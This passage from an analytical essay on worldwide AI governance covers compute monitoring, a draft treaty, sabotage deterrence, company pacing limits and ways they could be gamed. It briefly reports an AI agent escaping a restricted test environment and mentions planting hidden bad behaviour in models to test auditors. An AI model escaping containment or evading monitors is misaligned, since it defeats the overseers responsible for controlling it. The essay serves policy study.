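The most useful experiment would repeat the laboratory trial with current models and include people with some training in biology. If AI is a normal technology in this respect, completion rates should hardly change. A jump from 6.6% to 30% or 40% would be very hard to reconcile with that view. For an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the first trial had.

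AISI could repeat its hacking tests with skilled defenders trying to stop the attack. The spread of open models also provides a rough natural experiment. GLM-5.3 has been public since August 2026. If losses from cyberattacks rise sharply over the following year compared with their earlier trend, that would count against the idea that defenders benefit as much as attackers, while flat losses would support it. To measure whether AI is closing vulnerabilities, it is better to count how many of the flaws it finds are patched by users before anyone exploits them than to count all the flaws it finds.

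How developers respond when a test goes badly and a rival is about to launch would be evidence about races. If a developer delays despite a real loss to itself, that is some evidence against the Type-2a diagnosis, and if it relaxes the test, that is evidence for it.

Honest mistakes are the hardest to study, because the first clear case might be a catastrophe. Researchers can train hidden bad behavior into a model, give the model to testers who don't know what to look for, and count how often the testers find the behavior. If testers regularly miss such flaws, developers should distrust their own assurances that a system is safe. Finding nearly all of them would be reassuring only about the kinds of flaws the researchers thought to plant.

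## Proposals to monitor and limit AI worldwide

The main proposals for controlling AI worldwide call for monitoring its developers rather than everyone who uses it. This approach suits the risks of races between developers (Type-2a) and accidents by careful developers (Type-0), because in both cases the danger comes from a few large projects. It is also far less intrusive than the High-tech Panopticon, as long as only large projects can build dangerous AI.

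### Why governments would watch the chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy data and algorithms in seconds, but compute comes from physical machines. Kembery quotes a 2024 study in which Sastry and colleagues call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". He adds that few companies can afford the largest data centers, so regulators can leave everyone else alone. Regulators can also act before a dangerous model exists, because the amount of compute used in training roughly predicts what the model will be able to do.

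The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated than the market. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones.

Large training runs also use a lot of electricity. The table is based on the assumption that one chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^21 useful operations a month and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power used for cooling.

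| Operations in the training run | Chips needed to finish in a month | Power | American homes that use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 120,000 |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 12,000 |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1,200 |
| 10^22 | 10 | 14 kilowatts | 12 |

The site in the top row is hard to hide from satellites or its power company, while the one in the bottom row would fit in an office. Monitoring hardware is therefore a good way to detect the largest projects but a poor way to detect small ones. Similarly, the Baruch Plan could rely on controlling uranium only because bombs needed so much of it.

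### From a moratorium to a treaty

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to track every AI chip sold, cap the compute anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

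MIRI's governance team has since turned this demand into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous progress but let people keep using today's safe applications. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

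The two limits fit together because sixteen chips would take about five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations. People who own only a few chips can therefore be left out of the system without much risk, so the draft asks for deep inspection of data centers and almost no inspection of private life.

Scher and colleagues would outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce the research ban they would have to track what particular experts are working on. This would be far from universal surveillance because those experts are a tiny share of humanity, though they could be watched quite closely.

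Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would need access to each other's most valuable computers, including military ones, and members could use force against a violator as a last resort. Using force against a nuclear power would carry the same risk of world war as enforcing the Baruch Plan. The draft concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Deterrence by sabotage

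*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on states to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate them through AI. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They doubt that states will agree to a moratorium, and they reject a secret national project to build superintelligence first because rivals would find out and respond.

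The sabotage would escalate from spying to covert interference with a rival's training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like this standoff already exists. To make it more stable, they want governments to agree on these steps in advance, build data centers far from cities and allow some inspection.

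MAIM requires neither a world authority nor trust between states, but it works only if a state discovers its rival's project in time. If spies had a 10% chance each month (an invented figure) of discovering a dangerous project, they would discover a year-long project 72% of the time, but a three-month project only 27% of the time. Faster AI progress therefore weakens the deterrent by leaving spies less time to discover a project.

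Nuclear deterrence also has a clear line, since everyone can tell when a missile has landed, but nobody can say exactly when an ordinary commercial training run becomes a bid for dominance. A government that drew the line too early could start a war over a commercial product, while one that waited for proof could act too late. Sabotage may also fail to stop a project permanently, because the developer may have copies of the model elsewhere and can usually rebuild.

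The plan's second part, nonproliferation, deals with terrorists and is closer to ordinary export control. Governments would treat AI chips somewhat like the material for nuclear bombs, licensing their sale and tracking each one. Companies would protect their models' weights from theft and add safeguards against misuse. This would require monitoring chip buyers and AI companies, but little monitoring of the public. The third part, competitiveness, includes making more chips at home so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

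### Limits that the companies set

The leading companies have recently proposed limits of their own. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress, arguing that the work of preventing risks needs time to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and a slower pace at the frontier.

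On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives keeping people in charge as their reason for both building AI and limiting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their worry that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

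Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports on limits that Altman and Brockman proposed. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for it, say who would check compliance or set a penalty.

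Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. If the piece that actually comes next had probability *p*ᵢ, then over *N* pieces the model's loss is

−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gave the right piece a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better one that gave it a one in five chance would have a perplexity of 5. The limit would be a floor, which companies would agree not to go below until they met some safety milestone.

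Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the details in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

- Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it practices tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
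- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

One proposal would also track what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would catch more of the danger, but each addition would give companies another measure to dispute.

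Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a crude example of how companies could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, which makes the model's loss infinite, but the model might still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones exist, and it may sometimes be unclear whether a change counts as gaming. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add to it later.

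They also worry about "overhang", advances that companies discover but are not allowed to use. If algorithms become twice as efficient every 8.4 months, an estimate that Kembery cites, a two-year limit on training would leave companies with a sevenfold improvement to apply as soon as the limit ended. Thieves could steal the unused methods in the meantime. An overhang would make the limit harmful only if the later jump reduced safety by more than the delay had improved it. To keep the overhang small, Larsen and colleagues would also limit progress in the algorithms used for pretraining.

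In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose another way to slow frontier AI development: restricting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. They would rather define capabilities activities too broadly, and so restrict some harmless work, than let companies relabel dangerous work as harmless. The restriction would also create an overhang, because companies could switch the compute back to improving capabilities once the restriction ended.

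Outside evaluators have already begun checking AI companies, with mixed results. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the unusually good access that the evaluation group METR had to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Such evaluators can learn a great deal, but the public still has to trust their conclusions without seeing much of the evidence.

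Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company benefits from any rule that preserves the current ranking. This objection applies more strongly to voluntary limits than to the law Amodei proposes, which a legislature could write without following the companies' wishes.

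A developer in a race can stop, at least for a while, which counts in the companies' favor. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and the company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Altman and Brockman themselves argue that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

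### Cheaper training, spare chips and released models

Monitoring data centers works only while dangerous AI needs large ones, and that is already less true than most experts thought. On December 4, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 could therefore miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

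In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) raised a problem for treaties, worrying that computers outside any monitoring scheme might soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, if they weren't already. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Even so, the figures fit the view that better algorithms are producing much of the improvement that once came from adding chips.

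Yudkowsky recognized that a ceiling has to fall as algorithms improve. The estimated doubling time of 8.4 months could be anywhere from 5.3 to 13 months, and nobody knows how long the trend can last. If it continued at 8.4 months, a ceiling of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 7 × 10^21 after five years to rule out the same abilities, and seven chips could do that much work in a month. After ten years the ceiling would be 5 × 10^19, which one chip could reach in a day and a half. Even with a doubling time of 13 months, two chips could reach the ten-year ceiling in a month.

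If algorithms kept improving, the ceiling would have to keep falling, and inspectors would eventually have to visit ordinary offices and homes instead of data centers. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by banning research that improves algorithms, so that the ceiling could stay where it is and the agreement would not turn into mass surveillance. But McCandlish says AI is beginning to do more of this research, and a model running on fewer than 16 chips could do some of it without inspectors noticing.

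Chips that inspectors miss are a second way around the limits, because companies have already sold millions. Suppose the world has 20 million chips like the H100 and inspectors fail to find 1% of them (both figures are invented). A single government with all 200,000 missing chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. To prevent even one run of 10^24 operations within a year, inspectors could miss no more than about 80 chips, or one in 250,000. The missing chips are much less dangerous if they are scattered among thousands of owners, although Kembery expects training across many separate sites to become easier.

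This leak shrinks over time because chips wear out. If a quarter of the hidden chips failed each year and their owners couldn't buy more, less than a quarter would be left after five years. But if research kept doubling efficiency every 8.4 months, what the remaining chips could achieve would still double each year. Controlling the factories is therefore much more effective if research has stopped too.

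The most serious gap is released models, since a limit on training doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A compressed model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, so it would fit on eight 80-gigabyte chips, half the number that the draft agreement allows people to own without monitoring.

So far, no open model has given people anything near the ability to devastate civilization, so governments only have to stop companies from releasing one that would. If a model that could help one person kill billions became public, governments would have to search private computers or monitor how people used them, which would be close to Bostrom's universal surveillance scheme. The case for hardware controls therefore depends on acting early, and each dangerous release would make them less useful against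 Type-1 vulnerabilities.

Kembery instead proposes adding other controls as compute becomes a worse guide, such as rules on access to models, better protection of sensitive knowledge, and oversight of scattered computers that preserves their owners' privacy. Such oversight could work for one forbidden use, like the printer search, but not for every dangerous use of a general-purpose machine.

### Concentrated power and blocked defense

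In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and might not make anyone safer. A model is a general tool, like a pen or a computer, so its developer can't ensure that people use it well. He would regulate harmful uses rather than development. If only licensed companies and governments may have the strongest models, they gain an advantage that everybody else, limited to restricted versions, may never overcome. Howard also thinks defense needs many people with good tools, since they can find dangers that a few approved experts miss.

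Howard's objection is very strong against nonproliferation, which deliberately leaves the best models with a few companies and states. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which bars every company and government from building a superior model. Power would then shift to the inspectors, who would control what everyone may compute but would have no superintelligence themselves. Howard's critics can cite Anthropic's staged release of Mythos Preview as a help to defense, because it gave trusted defenders a head start. But someone has to decide which defenders to trust, and a small hospital or a poor country is unlikely to be among the first chosen.

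Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to electricity, make a related case for resilience. They think nonproliferation will fail because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that attempting it would leave the world dependent on a few suppliers, so one flaw in a popular model could affect everyone who used it. They would strengthen defenses where attacks arrive, such as email filters that stop fraudulent messages and screening of DNA orders, which work whether or not the attacker used AI.

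The two strategies can be complementary. Nonproliferation reduces the number of capable attackers, and resilience reduces each one's chance of success. They conflict only if restrictions also weaken the defenders. If a restriction multiplies the number of attackers by *a* and their chance of success by *d*, the expected number of successful attacks falls only when

*a* × *d* < 1.

Suppose a restriction left defenders with poorer tools, making each remaining attack three times as likely to succeed. If the restriction kept the technology from 80% of attackers, successful attacks would still fall by 40%. If models leaked and it kept the technology from only half of them, successful attacks would rise by 50%. So Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and their opponents wrong, only when a restriction leaks badly.

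Resilience offers less protection against a superintelligence that nobody can control, because there may be no particular point of attack to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such a system is speculative and that people will keep control through ordinary means, such as audits and limits on what AI may do. They therefore disagree with MIRI mainly about what AI will become, and comparing policies cannot settle that disagreement.

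### Would rival states comply?

Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The fear is reasonable, but how much a state gains by cheating depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a government, losing it is worth −1, and mutual restraint is worth 0. Let *D* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, which costs everyone *X*. If its rival keeps the agreement, a government gains by cheating only when (1 − *D*) × 1 is more than *D* × *X*, or

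*D* < 1/(1 + *X*).

If the disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, cheating is worthwhile only for a government that puts the risk of disaster below 10%. Two governments that both put it at 20% should want to keep the agreement. But if one of them expects the other to cheat, it does better by racing too, since it then at least has a chance of winning. A shared belief in the danger is therefore not enough unless each government can check that the other is complying, which is why Scher and colleagues make verification central.

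Governments might share that belief more than skeptics assume, because no ruler wants to lose power to a machine. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centers. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips, which may make cooperation harder. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes that the United States lead in setting linked national and international standards. Other countries may see this as a way to preserve an American advantage.

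Negotiations also take time. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a tariff cut of 26%. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. If algorithms became twice as efficient every 8.4 months, they would improve about 1,800-fold in 91 months, so a ceiling that seemed strict when the talks began would be very loose by the end.

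Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between how strict an agreement's rules are and how many states join. Strict rules drive away the powerful states that matter most, as with landmines and cyberwarfare, but rules weak enough to attract everyone achieve little. A single institution may also be slow to adapt and easier for companies to capture, and a public failure could discredit better plans. On the other hand, a single institution has more influence over governments, and poorer countries can take part in it more easily than in dozens of separate forums.

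For AI, an agreement among a few countries might be enough for some years. If nearly all the largest data centers are in the United States, China and a few allied countries, those countries could address most of the danger from races to develop AI without the consent of all 193 members of the United Nations. This advantage would disappear as training became cheaper.

### Bostrom's own view since 2025

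Bostrom's recent writing on AI is much less centralizing than the argument he is known for in this debate. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he compares three ways to organize the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically any intellectual work people can): a secret national program like the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory modeled on CERN, and ordinary companies in which people and governments around the world can buy shares.

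He sees much merit in the last of these. A country that owns part of the leading company has less reason to race against it or sabotage it, and the arrangement uses existing corporate law and property rights. The host government would still regulate the company, perhaps more strictly than now. But shares bring income more reliably than control, people with no savings can't buy any, and the host government could seize the company when it mattered most.

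*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues against long delays, from the standpoint of people alive today. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, because everyone now alive will die of aging or something else unless medicine improves enormously. If people have 40 years left on average and success would give them 1,400, then launching raises their life expectancy even when the chance *p* that everybody dies is very high:

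(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, so *p* < 97%.

Delaying the launch may still be worthwhile, since waiting may lower *p*. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If the launch has an 80% chance of going well, a year's delay is worth it when it raises that chance by more than 0.6 percentage points. A year of early research may not raise it that much, but tests on a nearly finished system could. Bostrom therefore often favors moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

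Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation. Anyone who counts them should accept far less risk and far more delay, since extinction would also prevent every later life. His 2019 argument for surveillance also deliberately considered only part of the question.

Neither paper favors a world authority or the monitoring of ordinary people. This is consistent with *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which stated only what general protection would require. But the brief pause would need someone who could hold back every developer that was close behind, and shared ownership of one company would not stop another from launching. Bostrom's preferred path therefore still needs some of the coordination that the other proposals are meant to provide.

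### The proposals side by side

The table lists the proposals roughly by how close they come to the universal scheme, with the High-tech Panopticon at the top for comparison.

| Proposal | Danger addressed | People monitored | Authority required | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech Panopticon | Type-1 from any technology | Everyone | Extreme: every state must take part | Error rates, and capture by a tyrant |
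| Yudkowsky's ban | Races and accidents | Owners of large clusters | Very high: force against any violator | Enforcement starts a major war |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Races, accidents and future misuse | Owners of more than 16 chips, and AI researchers | Very high: inspection of the United States and China | States refuse to join, or research continues in secret |
| Nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* | Type-1 misuse | Chip buyers and AI companies | Moderate: export controls among a few states | Models leak or companies release them |
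| Sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* | A bid for dominance by one state | Rival states' AI projects | Low: each state acts alone | Late detection, or escalation to war |
| Amodei's proposed law | Races and accidents | Leading AI companies | Moderate: national law, plus cooperation with China | Other countries don't follow |
| OpenAI's capability limits, with Kaplan's extra measures | Races and loss of control | Leading AI companies | Low at first: voluntary agreement | Companies game the measures or withdraw |
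| Bostrom's open global investment | Races and unequal gains | The company and its shareholders | Low to moderate: the host country's law | The host government takes control |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience | Misuse and ordinary accidents | Hardly anyone | Low: existing institutions | One attack is enough, or defenses come too late |
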